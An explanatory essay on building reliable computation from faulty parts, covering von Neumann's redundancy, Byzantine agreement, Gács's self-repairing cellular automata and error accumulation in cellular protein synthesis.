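The circuit's answer eventually has to act on the world. If a final gate reads the bundle and puts the result on one wire, the answer is again only as reliable as that gate. The alternative is to let the whole bundle act. For example, a sluice gate could have 1,000 small motors, each on its own wire. If 990 push it shut and 10 push it open, their combined force shuts it, and no circuit has to count the votes. The frame and hinges of the sluice gate then belong to the trusted base, since the vote can't correct for a broken hinge.

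### What the redundancy costs

Von Neumann first proved that errors can be controlled with a simpler method, which triples the circuit again for every extra step in its longest chain of gates. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many gates. Using bundles of wires takes far fewer gates. In his NAND version, a bundle counted as a 1 if at least 93% of its wires carried 1, as a 0 if at most 7% did, and as a malfunction otherwise. This version requires gates that fail less than 1.07% of the time. If gates fail 0.5% of the time, a step malfunctions about 3% of the time with bundles of 1,000 wires, and two or three times in ten billion with bundles of 10,000.

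He applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, it would need bundles of 14,000 wires. Bundles a quarter larger would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. He judged the method impractical with the technology of the day, though perhaps not for components as small as neurons.

Reliability improves so fast with bundle size that the bundles need to grow only with the logarithm of the computation's length. The w log w figure in the lock-in proposal comes from this. Pippenger credits von Neumann with a rough argument for it, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov with the rigorous proof.

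Some functions do need the logarithmic factor. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, proved this for the parity function, which tells whether the number of 1s among the inputs is odd, after finding errors in an earlier proof. Misreading a single input reverses the answer, so the circuit must read every input several times. If a circuit reads each of a million inputs three times, with a 1% chance of error per reading, it will on average misread one input all three times. More inputs therefore require more readings of each.

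Most functions need fewer extra gates for protection. In *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, Pippenger (1985) showed that for almost all functions, protection increases the number of gates by no more than a constant factor. The claim about almost all functions has limited practical use, because almost all functions of n inputs need about 2ⁿ/n gates even without faults, which is far too many to build if n is large. But the result also covers many specific functions.

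Redundancy takes time as well. In one version of Pippenger's scheme, computing and correcting steps alternate, so the computation takes about twice as long.

### Three copies and their voters

Engineers have mostly used a smaller version of this idea, triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a module do the same work and a voter passes on the majority result. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, calculated its reliability under permanent faults. If each module survives a mission with probability R and the voter is perfect, the system survives with probability 3R² − 2R³. If there is a single voter that survives with probability v, the system survives with probability v(3R² − 2R³), which can never exceed v.

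Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore put three voters after each trio of modules, one for each module in the next trio. A broken voter then does no more damage than a broken module. They considered a computer with a 37% chance of getting through its mission. Using three whole computers with one perfect vote at the end would lower that to about 31%, because at least two of the three would probably break. But dividing the computer into 67 modules, tripling each one and using voters that are 99.9% reliable raises the chance to 95%. The chance peaks at 98.8% with about 1,000 modules. Beyond that, the extra voters add more faults than they prevent.

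The same formula implies a problem for machines meant to run for billions of years, because tripling helps only while each module is more likely than not to still be working. If modules break permanently at a constant rate, that period ends after about 69% of their average lifetime, and from then on three modules with a vote are less reliable than one alone.

*Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) extends the theory to permanent faults, provided that good parts periodically replace the failed ones. The equipment that makes, checks and fits those parts can also fail.

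### What the proofs assume

Every result so far depends on gates failing independently of one another. Von Neumann called his own assumption about faults unrealistic. He expected a gate's chance of failure to depend on its inputs, history and surroundings, and to differ from one gate to another. A hot spot on a chip or a bad batch of parts could give thousands of neighbouring wires the same wrong value, and the next layer of votes would then pass the error on.

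His method also starts from a circuit diagram drawn as though every gate were perfect. If the designer puts "less" where the diagram should have "greater", all 14,000 copies of the comparison will be wrong in the same way. The Space Shuttle's designers guarded against shared software mistakes. According to *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), four of the Shuttle's computers ran in step and voted, while a fifth ran separately written software as a backup.

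The wiring must also never change. In *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, Gacs (1986) points out that von Neumann had to assume his intricate connections were immune to error. In some programmable chips, the connections are themselves stored as bits that radiation can flip.

Under these assumptions, von Neumann's result partly addresses the worry about interpreters. A machine doesn't need a perfect component to do its checking, because faulty checkers can limit one another's errors.

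### When an adversary picks the faults

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has asked what happens if an adversary chooses which parts to corrupt. He started from triple redundancy with a single voter. If faults are random, one voter may be good enough because it is a small part of the code, but an adversary would target it.

Bundles remove the single voter but don't solve this problem. In von Neumann's vacuum-tube example, one bundle is only about 1/2,500 of the machine, but an adversary who controls it can completely reverse one signal even if every other part works. Larger machines are more exposed in this respect because each bundle is a smaller share of the machine. If the machine has a single output wire, the adversary needs to control only the last gate.

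Ngo suggested running many copies of an algorithm with no voter or other overseer between them and the output channel. The sound copies, being the majority, would "overpower" the corrupted ones. Copies that agreed would merge into something stronger, copies that disagreed would fight, and the channel would stay closed until the conflict ended. He noted that a lot depends on what the copies run on. On an ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, a corrupted copy could loop forever and keep the others from running, so the machine would have to force all the copies to run in parallel. He was struck that such simple assumptions had led him to something like a model of agency, and almost of politics.

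The suggestion is still a sketch, and its hardest part is the rule that ends the fight. Something has to keep the channel closed, measure which group is strongest and then let that group in. If a short piece of code does this, the adversary will attack that code. The rule could work if the physics of the machine carries it out, as with the motors on the sluice gate, because changing how forces add up is much harder than changing a program.

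Someone who had designed systems to resist attack replied to Ngo that he first needed to set limits on the adversary, because nothing works against an unlimited one. With such a limit, engineers can design hardware that tolerates, for example, any N corrupt transistors. Someone who had worked on the lock-in proposal of Finnveden and colleagues recommended von Neumann's lectures, which cover a faulty voter but not an adversary. Another reader proposed adding up the votes in pairs, then adding the pairs, and so on, though the final addition would still happen in one place. Ngo objected that the adversary could still corrupt the voting mechanism, and the reader agreed.

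### Agreement and control

Some of the replies pointed to the Byzantine generals problem, in which a group of computers, or nodes, must agree on a decision even though some of them are faulty and may send any message, including different messages to different nodes. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* credits Lamport, Shostak and Pease with proving in 1982 that a group needs at least 3f + 1 nodes to reach agreement when f of them are faulty.

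Three nodes can't reliably agree if even one of them is faulty. Suppose node 1 must send "open" or "shut" to nodes 2 and 3. Node 2 receives "open", but node 3 reports that it received "shut". Either node 1 sent conflicting messages or node 3 gave a false report, and node 2 can't tell which. If node 3 is faulty, node 2 should follow node 1 and choose "open". But if node 1 is faulty, node 3 is in the same position with the messages reversed, so the same rule makes it choose "shut", and the two sound nodes disagree.

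A fourth node solves the problem. Node 1 sends its message to the other three, they tell one another what they received, and each takes the majority of the three versions. If node 1 is faulty, the other three are sound and end up with the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. If one of the receivers is faulty, each sound receiver still has two true versions against a single false one.

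The same reasoning covers larger groups. If 3f nodes could agree despite f faulty ones, three computers could each simulate f of the nodes and agree despite one faulty computer, which is impossible.

One reply to Ngo mentioned the Dolev–Strong protocol, which needs fewer nodes because they sign their messages. If node 1 signs both "open" and "shut", node 3 can show node 2 the proof. The protocol assumes that nobody can forge a signature, that the number of nodes is known, and that the nodes exchange messages in synchronized rounds, with more rounds than there are faulty nodes.

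None of this determines who controls a single output. In the original problem, each general commands his own army, so a traitor can order only his own troops to retreat, but Ngo was asking about nodes that share one channel.

Suppose four nodes control one valve, and the three sound ones agree to keep it shut. If the faulty node has its own wire to the valve and any one wire can open it, the valve opens anyway. A circuit that opens the valve only when three nodes signal for it would prevent this, but that circuit is a voter, and the adversary can attack it. One reader suggested that the nodes elect a leader as overseer. The leader would then have sole control of the channel, and an adversary could corrupt it after the election.

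Giving each node its own motor on the valve comes closest to what Ngo wanted, since three equal motors can hold the valve shut against one. The adversary must then corrupt more nodes or tamper with the motors or the valve. An engineer can check a valve and four motors much more thoroughly than a processor. But if the machine runs unattended for a billion years, something has to maintain them.

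## A cellular automaton that repairs its own error correction

Von Neumann's proof assumes that the voters and wires stay where the designer put them. In 1986 Gács dropped that assumption by studying machines whose parts are all identical, so nothing permanent marks one part as a voter and another as a wire. He pointed out that the error-correcting organization in such a uniform medium exists only in "software", and that the errors it is meant to correct can disable it. He then designed a medium that repairs its own organization, and proved that it can carry out arbitrarily long computations. This is the closest thing to a proof that an interpreter held in software can keep itself sound.

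Gács used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold one of a fixed number of states. At each tick of a clock, every cell updates its state using the same rule, called the transition function, which depends only on the cell's current state and those of its two neighbours. With a suitable rule, and a program and data written into the starting states, the row can compute anything an ordinary computer can. Gács added noise, so at each tick every cell has a small chance e of taking a state other than the one the rule prescribes.

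### Why a local vote fails

Suppose the row stores only one bit, so it starts as all 0s or all 1s. The obvious rule is for each cell to take the majority value of itself and its two neighbours. This removes a single wrong 1 from a row of 0s. But if two adjacent cells go wrong, as in 001100, each 1 has another 1 beside it, so both stay 1. Such pairs accumulate, and Gács estimated that the row loses its content after about e⁻² steps. If e is one in a thousand, that is about a million steps, and lengthening the row does not increase this number.

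Voting over a wider neighbourhood doesn't solve the problem. At the edge of a long block of 1s in a row of 0s, a cell has 0s on one side and 1s on the other, and nothing nearby shows which side is wrong. The positive rates conjecture was that every one-dimensional automaton with this kind of noise eventually loses all trace of its starting state. Gács's automaton is a counterexample to it.

Tsirelson had already kept a bit in a one-dimensional row in 1976, but he used three kinds of component, and their arrangement changed over time according to a plan that errors could not affect. *A local automaton for the 2D toric code* (2024) gives a simpler modern proof that his scheme works, and calls Gács's automaton "extremely complicated" by comparison. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from moving the plan into software. Gács remarks in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (2018),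 a revision of a 2001 paper, that in one dimension, keeping a single bit seems to take all the organization needed for reliable computation in general. In such a row, nobody knows how to protect a stored goal without also protecting an interpreter.

### Colonies that act as larger cells

Gács divides the row into blocks of Q cells, called colonies. Each colony simulates one cell of a second, larger automaton, taking U ticks, called a work period, for each step.

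Each cell's state is a string of bits divided into fields. The address field gives the cell's position in its colony, and the age field counts the ticks since the work period began. The info fields together store three copies of the larger cell's state. Other fields carry messages and intermediate results. Because the rule can refer to address and age, cells that follow the same rule can do different jobs. For example, the rule can make cells with addresses below 50 copy their left neighbour's message between ticks 40 and 60.

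Gács's lectures, *Reliably computing cellular automata*, set out the work period step by step:

1. The colony takes the majority of the three copies of its info.
2. It fetches the states of the two neighbouring colonies.
3. It computes the larger cell's next state.
4. It writes the result, in three copies, into a holding field and leaves the info alone.
5. It does all this twice more, using two other holding fields.
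6. In one final tick, every cell replaces its info with the majority of its own three holding fields.

The colony idles briefly between stages, so a short burst of faults can spoil only one stage. If the burst spoils one of the three computations, the final vote discards that result. If it changes the info in a few cells, the majority vote at the start of the next work period restores it.

The scheme depends on correct addresses and ages, which the cells can check locally. If the addresses read 5, 6, 41, 8, 9, the neighbours show that 41 should be 7. For short runs of bad cells, Gács uses two rules called Purge and Heal. Suppose the addresses read 4, 5, 71, 72, 8, 9. The two middle addresses are consecutive, but a run of two is too short to count as valid, so Purge marks both cells as dead. Heal then revives them with the addresses 6 and 7, which fit the cells on either side.

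### Three levels in numbers

A colony built this way gives a wrong result only if at least two separate faults occur during one work period. There are QU occasions for a fault, one for each cell at each tick, so the chance of two is roughly (QUe)². One level of simulation therefore changes the fault probability from e to about ce², where c = (QU)².

Suppose each colony has 100 cells and each work period lasts 1,000 ticks. Then QU is 10⁵ and c is 10¹⁰. If the physical cells go wrong once in 10¹² ticks, and colonies of larger cells simulate still larger ones in the same way, the figures are:

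| Level | Physical cells per cell | Ticks per step | Chance of a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻²⁶ |

About a thousand faults occur among the physical cells beneath a level-4 cell during each of its steps, yet the step almost never comes out wrong. Adding levels reduces the error rate only if the physical cells' error rate is below a threshold, here 10⁻¹⁰. If the physical cells err once in 10⁹ ticks, the same formula gives error rates of 10⁻⁸ at level 2 and 10⁻⁶ at level 3, so each added level increases the error rate.

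Gács doesn't prove the formula in quite this form, because the larger cells behave too messily under noise. Instead, he tracks patches of damage. He counts damage at one level only where, roughly, damage struck at least twice at the level below, so the probability still falls from e to about e². His lectures give a more cautious bound, in which the exponent grows by half from one level to the next instead of doubling, which is still enough.

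### Rebuilding the structure

A big enough burst of errors can wipe out several neighbouring colonies. The larger cells that would have repaired the lost information then no longer exist, because they consisted only of those colonies working together. The lowest level has to restore the colonies before the higher levels can do anything.

Gács's automaton destroys what remains of a damaged colony and builds a new one. If a cell stays inconsistent with a neighbour in its own colony for too long, a slow rule called Decay kills it. That leaves the next cell without a proper neighbour, and the decay spreads until the whole fragment is gone. A rule called Grow then lets an intact colony extend a row of new cells into the gap. If these cells don't complete a new colony within a set time, they are erased.

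Noise can also produce a complete colony with consistent addresses in the wrong place. Purge and Heal detect no error in it, because every cell agrees with its neighbours. But the misplaced colony runs the same program as any other, so it simulates a misplaced larger cell, whose program also includes Purge. The larger cell dies because it belongs to too short a run of consistent larger cells. The colony records this result in each of its three rounds of computation, takes a final majority vote, and then all its cells die together.

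Correct information also passes downward. At the last tick of a work period, the colony overwrites its info with a fresh encoding of the larger cell's state. If that state is correct, the new encoding replaces any errors the colony had accumulated. The still larger cell above corrects the larger cell in the same way.

### Rules the cells do not have to store

A general-purpose computer reads its program from memory. If each colony did that, a burst of noise could alter the program, and the colony would then faithfully follow the wrong rules, just as a broken interpreter can misapply a perfectly preserved goal. Voting among copies of the program would help, but the colony would also need rules for the vote.

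Gács therefore builds the rules into the transition function. Write them as a string of bits R. One of the instructions available to the cells is

Work ← R(Index)

which puts the bit of R at position Index into the cell's work field. The cell does not look this bit up in its own state, because the list of bits is part of how every cell behaves. In each work period, the colony uses this instruction to write a new copy of R across its work fields. It adds a short program that can interpret R, the number of the level and the states of the three colonies involved, and then runs the computation. Even if noise had scrambled the whole work area beforehand, the colony would still use the right rules.

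Since the larger cell follows R, it has the same instruction, and its own colony can write out R for the level above. This is called forced self-simulation. It is not circular because R contains the instruction to fetch its bits, not a copy of itself.

The trusted base of the whole hierarchy is thus the transition function of the smallest cell. The proof assumes that faults "change the local state but not the local transition function". A fault may leave the cell in any wrong state, but at the next tick the cell follows its transition function again. The noise is otherwise loosely restricted. Gács compares it to an adversary who may pick the wrong states and correlate the faults, provided that any k chosen cells and ticks all go wrong together with probability at most eᵏ. This condition is weaker than the full independence that von Neumann's proof requires, but it still excludes a single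 event that upsets thousands of cells at once.

The row can carry any other program on a separate track, including a stored goal and the software that acts on it, but it will preserve a mistake in that software just as reliably. Someone must also write the starting states, which in most such constructions form an elaborate hierarchy. Gács later designed a version for remembering a small amount of information that can start with every cell in the same state and organize itself into colonies.

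### Toom's rule and the three-dimensional design

In two dimensions, a far simpler rule can preserve a bit. Under Andrei Toom's rule, each cell on a grid takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. If a square block of 1s is surrounded by 0s, the cell at its north-east corner has 0s to its north and east, so it changes to 0. The cells just west and south of it then also have 0s to their north and east, so they change next, and the block disappears from that corner inward in a number of steps proportional to its width.

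A more symmetric vote works worse. If each cell also counts its southern and western neighbours, the corner cell has three 1s out of five and doesn't change. Random noise can shrink a round island of radius r, but only at a speed of about 1/r. If all the noise turns 0s into 1s, with probability 0.01, the island also grows at a speed of about 0.01, so any island with a radius of more than about 100 expands. Toom's rule shrinks islands at a speed that doesn't depend on their size, so it can overcome weak noise even when all the noise flips cells to the same value. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, reports simulations in which Toom's rule preserves the bit at fault rates up to about 6%.

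*A Simple Three-Dimensional Real-Time Reliable Cellular Array* (Gács and Reif, 1988) turns this memory into a computer. It replaces each cell of any one-dimensional automaton with a plane of identical copies. At every tick, each cell first applies Toom's rule within its plane to remove errors, then applies the original automaton's rule across the planes to compute. The error-correcting code is simple repetition, and correcting errors doesn't slow the computation. Each cell's physical position determines its place in the computation, so there are no stored addresses for noise to corrupt.

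Their proof works only for fault rates below 10⁻²⁸. They calculated this bound because a referee insisted, and called it "ridiculously small". Piotr Berman soon raised the bound to 10⁻⁷ with a different proof, and experiments by Charles Bennett suggested that Toom's rule tolerates a fault rate of about 5%.

The design has two physical drawbacks. All cells must update at the same moment, which is unrealistic for a very large machine. Correcting an error also discards information, and every such irreversible operation gives off heat that must escape through the machine's surface. A cube of 1,000 cells on each side has about 170 cells for every surface cell, and a cube of a million on each side has about 170,000, so a large enough cube would overheat. In practice the problem is milder, since the planes need only grow with the logarithm of the computation's length. The machine would be a long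 rod, and with planes of 200 by 200 cells, each cell on its sides would have to shed the heat of about 50 cells. That number still rises as the computation gets longer, so the machine cannot grow without limit. Gács's one-dimensional row leaves two dimensions free for cooling, and his later version also works without a common clock.

### How long a finite machine remembers

The theorems about storing information forever concern infinite rows and grids. A finite automaton eventually loses its stored information if noise can put it in any state. Suppose that at each tick, whatever the machine is doing, each cell independently has at least a 1% chance of turning to 0. With 100 cells, the chance that they all turn to 0 at once is at least 10⁻²⁰⁰. This will eventually happen and erase all the original content.

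Forgetting can take an extremely long time. For Toom's rule on a square grid with L cells on each side and opposite edges joined, Gács cites a proof by Berman and Simon that the memory lasts more than 2^(cL) steps, where c is a constant that depends on the noise. A machine that runs for a billion years at a billion steps per second takes about 3 × 10²⁵ steps. If c were 1, a grid of 85 by 85 cells would be enough, and each additional row and column would double the time. If c were 0.1, the grid would need 850 cells on each side. So transient faults are no serious obstacle to keeping a goal for a billion years, as long as the noise stays weak and the cells keep working.

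### A Turing machine with an unreliable head

A Turing machine has a single active part, the head, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. *A reliable Turing machine* (Çapuni and Gács, 2021) shows how to make such a machine reliable if faults happen only at the head. This restriction is needed because, if every symbol on the tape could decay, a fixed share of them would do so at each step, while the head could repair only a few.

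Even so, a run of faults can write nonsense over a long stretch of tape and leave the head in the middle of it. The machine groups tape cells into colonies and does each computation three times before a vote, much as the automaton does. The head also makes frequent short zigzags, so it detects an inconsistency before going far in the wrong direction. Each machine in the hierarchy simulates a larger one with the same program. Çapuni and Gács hard-wire this program into the lowest machine, and "therefore faults cannot corrupt it".

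*A Reliable Turing Machine*, Capuni's shorter account of the construction, explains that a burst of faults can erase any head except the lowest. The lowest head is hardware, but each higher head is information on the tape of the machine below it. The lowest machine's program therefore has to be able to cope with a missing head.

A computation of t steps takes the reliable machine about t(log t)^(α log log t) steps, where α is an unspecified constant. The extra factor grows more slowly than any power of t, but if α were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, a computation of a million steps would still take about 400,000 times as long. Once the answer is on the tape, it is correct at any given later time with probability close to 1.

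### A partial simulation and newer proofs

Nobody seems to have run the full one-dimensional automaton. *Squeezing codes* (2025) calls even a numerical implementation "prohibitively daunting". Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami (2024), in *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton*, simulated part of a simplified version that Lawrence Gray published as a guide to Gács's work. Each cell has 293 bits and can read five neighbours on either side, and each colony has 271 cells. They left out the self-simulation, so the simulation included only the lowest level's repair of addresses and ages.

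At every step they replaced the contents of randomly chosen cells with random bits, and after 500 steps they stopped the noise. The row recovered its original pattern when half the cells were hit at each step, but not when 60% or more were. In some runs at 60%, the addresses came back in order but shifted along the row, so every cell agreed with its neighbours although the colonies were in the wrong places. The results were better than the team expected, but little can be concluded from them about long-term reliability, because a work period in this version lasts 34,688 steps and the noise covered less than 2% of one.

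Masumori and colleagues also found mistakes in Gray's guide. One rule required a cell to use its own position in the row, which it cannot find out. Two other rules each needed the other's result first. A rule for the self-simulation refers to a cell that is out of reach, and they saw no easy fix, though they note that Gács's original does not have this problem. Gács thanks the logician Robert Solovay for finding important errors in a draft of his own paper, which is roughly 160 pages long, most of them taken up by the proof.

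A computer-checked proof of the one-dimensional theorem would therefore be valuable, but neither that nor a much simpler proof seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest formal work may be *Formalization of 1D Cellular Automata Theory* (Dieterichs, 2026), which proves twelve main theorems in the proof checker Lean about which languages one-dimensional automata can recognize without noise. *A Perturbed Cellular Automaton with Two Phase Transitions for the Ergodicity* (Marsan, Sablik and Törmä, 2026) takes Gács's theorem as given and uses it to build an automaton that loses stored information under very weak noise, keeps it under slightly stronger noise and loses it again under very strong noise. A machine that passes its tests at one fault rate may therefore still fail at a lower one.

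Progress has been faster on simple memories in two and three dimensions. Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues proved in *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) that when all cells update together, a majority vote on a grid makes a robust memory if and only if its neighbourhood looks different after a half turn. This is true of Toom's rule but not of the symmetric vote.

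Squeezing codes correct errors without a majority vote. In one of them, a cell first becomes 1 if it or either horizontal neighbour is 1, and at the next tick it stays 1 only if it and both vertical neighbours are 1. Each round widens an island of 1s but removes its top and bottom rows, so an island six rows high is gone after three rounds. *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (Chakraborty and Lee, 2026) proves that this code still works in two dimensions when cells apply the two rules at random moments with no common clock. The code fails in three dimensions, but the paper introduces another that works in both. This removes the need for synchronized updates when storing a bit, but not when computing with it.

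### When a cell breaks for good

In a physical machine, the transition function would be a cell's transistors and wiring, along with the power supply and clock that drive them. The theorem would not apply to a programmable chip that kept the rule in rewritable memory, so the rule has to be fixed in the physical structure of the circuitry.

Hardware also wears out. A cell with a burnt-out transistor breaks the rule at every tick from then on. The theorem assumes that such a run of faults is vanishingly unlikely, so it does not cover even one permanently broken cell. In a single row where cells communicate only with their neighbours, a dead cell cuts the row in two because no message can get past it. As more cells die, the pieces get shorter, and each has only the memory of a small finite machine.

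The three-dimensional design would handle a broken cell better, because the other cells in its plane can outvote it. But if the cells to the north and east of a sound cell are both stuck at 1, they outvote it every time and it stays at 1 too. With enough broken cells, whole planes will fail. Voting stops helping by the time half the parts have broken, as with triple modular redundancy. A large machine reaches that point as soon as a small one, so making the machine larger no longer gives an exponential gain.

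Gács's repair rules rewrite the states of existing cells but do not make new ones, so they can't fix cells that fail permanently. Gács acknowledged in 1986 that permanent failures might matter more in practice than temporary ones, and that mathematicians had studied them less. He expected many of his techniques to work for permanent failures too.

The design would at least make replacement easy. All cells are alike, so one kind of spare fits everywhere, and a new cell can be installed blank because its neighbours will supply its address, age and information. But a flaw in the factory's template for the circuit would be a common-mode fault, shared by every cell made from it, and the flawed cells would become the majority as they replaced worn-out ones.

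## Living cells, whose protein-making machinery makes itself

Gács's cells can restore one another's contents but can't make new cells. Living cells make nearly all their own parts, including the parts that read their genes.

A cell stores its genes in DNA, as long strings of four chemical letters. To make a protein, it copies a gene into messenger RNA, which has the letter U where DNA has T. A molecular machine called a ribosome moves along the messenger RNA three letters at a time, joining amino acids into a chain. Each group of three letters is called a codon. Three of the 64 codons mark the end of a protein. The others specify only 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have several codons. Tlusty (2010) describes this genetic code as a molecular dictionary.

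Small molecules called transfer RNAs bring the amino acids. One end pairs with a codon, and an enzyme loads an amino acid onto the other end. The ribosome checks whether the transfer RNA fits the codon, but hardly checks which amino acid it carries. If an enzyme loaded serine onto the transfer RNAs for a leucine codon, ribosomes would put serine at that codon in every protein, even though the DNA hadn't changed.

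DNA is therefore the stored text, and the ribosomes, transfer RNAs and loading enzymes are its interpreter. All the loading enzymes and about a third of a bacterial ribosome are protein, so earlier ribosomes and enzymes made them. *Origins of Genetic Coding* calls this relationship reflexive because the genes specify, through a code, the enzymes that carry out that code. No cell starts from DNA alone, since each daughter cell also receives working ribosomes and enzymes when its parent divides.

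Cells interpret their DNA far less accurately than they copy it. According to *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis*, they make about one error in 100 million letters when they copy DNA, one in a million when they copy it into RNA, and one in 10,000 codons when ribosomes decode the RNA. Estimates vary, and *Aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases*, a review of the loading enzymes, estimates that 15% of average-length proteins contain a wrong amino acid. Single-celled organisms often copy their genomes perfectly, but according to *Evolution of Robustness to Protein Mistranslation by Accelerated Protein Turnover*, no cell ever makes all its proteins perfectly.

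### Errors that feed on themselves

In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel pointed out that some of these errors must occur in the proteins that do the translating. A badly made loading enzyme may attach the wrong amino acid more often. The next enzymes would then contain more errors and make the mistake even more often, even though the DNA stays correct.

Harley (1979), in *Aging, Protein Synthesis, and Mistranslation in Cultured Human Cells*, sets out Orgel's mathematics. Orgel first assumed that the error rate p grows in proportion to itself, which makes it increase exponentially however weak the feedback is. In 1970 he corrected this to

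p′ = R + a·p

where p is the error rate in one generation of machinery and p′ the rate in the next. R is the error rate of perfectly built machinery, and a measures how strongly existing errors cause new ones. Starting from perfect machinery, the error rate after n generations is

R(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

If a is below 1, this sum approaches R/(1 − a). If a is 1 or more, it grows without limit. With R at one error per 10,000 amino acids, the errors per 10,000 are:

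| a | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Generation 30 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 3.6 | 26 | 1,182 | runs away |

In the bottom row, almost 12% of amino acids are wrong by generation 30, and the machinery would fail long before the equation reached impossible values. Biologists called this runaway growth in errors the error catastrophe, and many adopted it as a theory of ageing, although Orgel had not proposed it as one.

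Several things keep *a* low. Many wrong amino acids land in places where they hardly matter, as *The Phenotype of Many Independently Isolated +1 Frameshift Suppressor Mutants* notes. *Exceptional error minimization in putative primordial genetic codes* (Novozhilov and Koonin, 2009) describes how codons that differ by one letter mostly stand for the same amino acid or a similar one, so a ribosome that misreads a letter often does little harm. Cells also break down many faulty proteins. An enzyme that stops working altogether adds no errors, unlike one that still works quickly but inaccurately.

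Hoffmann (1974) and Kirkwood and Holliday (1975) replaced the constant a with models of how damaged enzymes behave. They found a threshold of accuracy below which translation deteriorates until it collapses and above which it can stay accurate indefinitely. Bedian (1982), in *The Possible Role of Assignment Catalysts in the Origin of the Genetic Code*, adds that even above the threshold, the same system can settle into a second, error-filled stable state if it starts with enough errors.

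A simple model with invented numbers shows how both states can exist. Suppose a loading enzyme has 100 critical amino acids. If all of them are right, it errs once in 10,000 times. If any is wrong, it works at 1% of normal speed and errs half the time. At low error rates, a is about 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5, and errors settle at about 2 in 10,000, as Orgel's equation predicts. If something raises the error rate to 1%, the rate falls to 0.86%, 0.69% and 0.50% over the next three generations and keeps falling. But from 1.5% it climbs to 1.7%, 2.2%, 3.9%, 18% and finally 50%. By then practically every enzyme is damaged, so damaged enzymes do all the loading despite being slow.

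In this example, if a brief shock pushes the error rate above about 1.3%, the cell does not return to its accurate state, even with perfect DNA. Orgel's equation does not capture this, because when *a* is fixed below 1, the error rate always recovers. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) applies the same reasoning to self-copying space probes and states that living cells normally operate above the threshold.

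### Tests in bacteria and human cells

The antibiotic streptomycin makes bacterial ribosomes misread codons, so researchers can use it to add errors to the protein-making machinery and see whether they multiply. In *Mistranslation in E. coli* (1977), Edelmann and Gallant counted errors in living bacteria using flagellin, the protein that forms a bacterium's whip-like tail. Flagellin normally contains no cysteine, so any cysteine in it must be an error. They grew the bacteria with radioactive cysteine, purified the flagellin and measured its radioactivity. Normal bacteria had about six cysteines per 10,000 flagellin molecules, and low doses of streptomycin greatly increased this number.

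Gallant and his colleagues later showed that the error rate under streptomycin could settle at 50 times the normal level. The population kept growing, though more slowly, and no more cells than usual died. If a had been above 1, the error rate would have kept climbing. This is strong evidence against a runaway at that dose, though the flagellin test detects only a few kinds of misreading. Higher doses of such antibiotics do kill the bacteria.

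Human fibroblasts, the cells that make connective tissue, allowed a test more relevant to ageing. In a dish they divide a limited number of times and then stop. If accumulating errors made them stop, old cultures should make more errors than young ones.

Harley starved fibroblasts of the amino acid histidine, so their ribosomes often inserted glutamine in its place. This changes a protein's electric charge, and the faulty proteins form a row of separate spots when an electric field pulls them through a gel. From the strength of the spots and a computer model of translation, Harley estimated that cells that were not starving made about 1.1 errors per 10,000 histidine codons in both young and old cultures. Cells from people with progeria or Werner syndrome, two diseases that resemble rapid ageing, did not make unusually many errors either.

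Three lines of virus-transformed fibroblasts made two to five times as many errors as their normal counterparts. Transformed cells can keep dividing indefinitely, so a higher error rate evidently doesn't stop a lineage from continuing.

Wojtyk and Goldstein (1982), in *Clonal selection in cultured human fibroblasts*, found, more surprisingly, that protein-making errors became rarer as a culture aged. They broke open cells and gave the extracts an artificial messenger RNA made entirely of the letter U. Its only codon, UUU, codes for phenylalanine, so any leucine in the product was an error. The error rate was 27 per 10,000 at 22 doublings and 2.5 per 10,000 at 74.

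Young cells that grew slowly on a poor diet erred as often as fast-growing ones, so slower growth did not cause the fall in errors. The error rate also did not change in old cultures kept for 16 weeks with little cell division. Wojtyk and Goldstein then isolated 12 single cells and grew a separate population, or clone, from each. None of the clones became more accurate with age, and in two of them the error rate suddenly rose three- to fivefold. Wojtyk and Goldstein concluded that the accurate lineages in the mixed culture had outgrown the others. Orgel had suggested selection among cells as a way to escape the catastrophe, because he doubted that mechanisms inside the cell would be enough.

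Many later studies also found no increase in errors in old cells, according to *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*. These results are strong evidence against the error catastrophe as a general cause of ageing. They don't rule it out in every cell, because a test on millions of cells can miss a few that have collapsed, and cells that died of it would no longer be in the sample.

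### Changing the accuracy of the ribosome

Mutations in the ribosome itself allow a more direct test of whether errors do harm. Mice with an error-prone ribosome age prematurely. *The control of translational accuracy is a determinant of healthy ageing* (von der Haar, Leadsham and colleagues, 2017) reports that less accurate translation shortened the survival of yeast cells that had stopped dividing.

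Martinez-Miguel, Lujan and colleagues (2021), in *Increased fidelity of protein synthesis extends lifespan*, tried the opposite change. They compared the ribosomal protein RPS23 across species and found the amino acid lysine at one position in almost all of them. The exceptions were some archaea (single-celled organisms resembling bacteria) that live in very hot places and have arginine there instead. The team made this one substitution in yeast, worms and flies, and all three lived longer, by 9% to 23% across the experiments.

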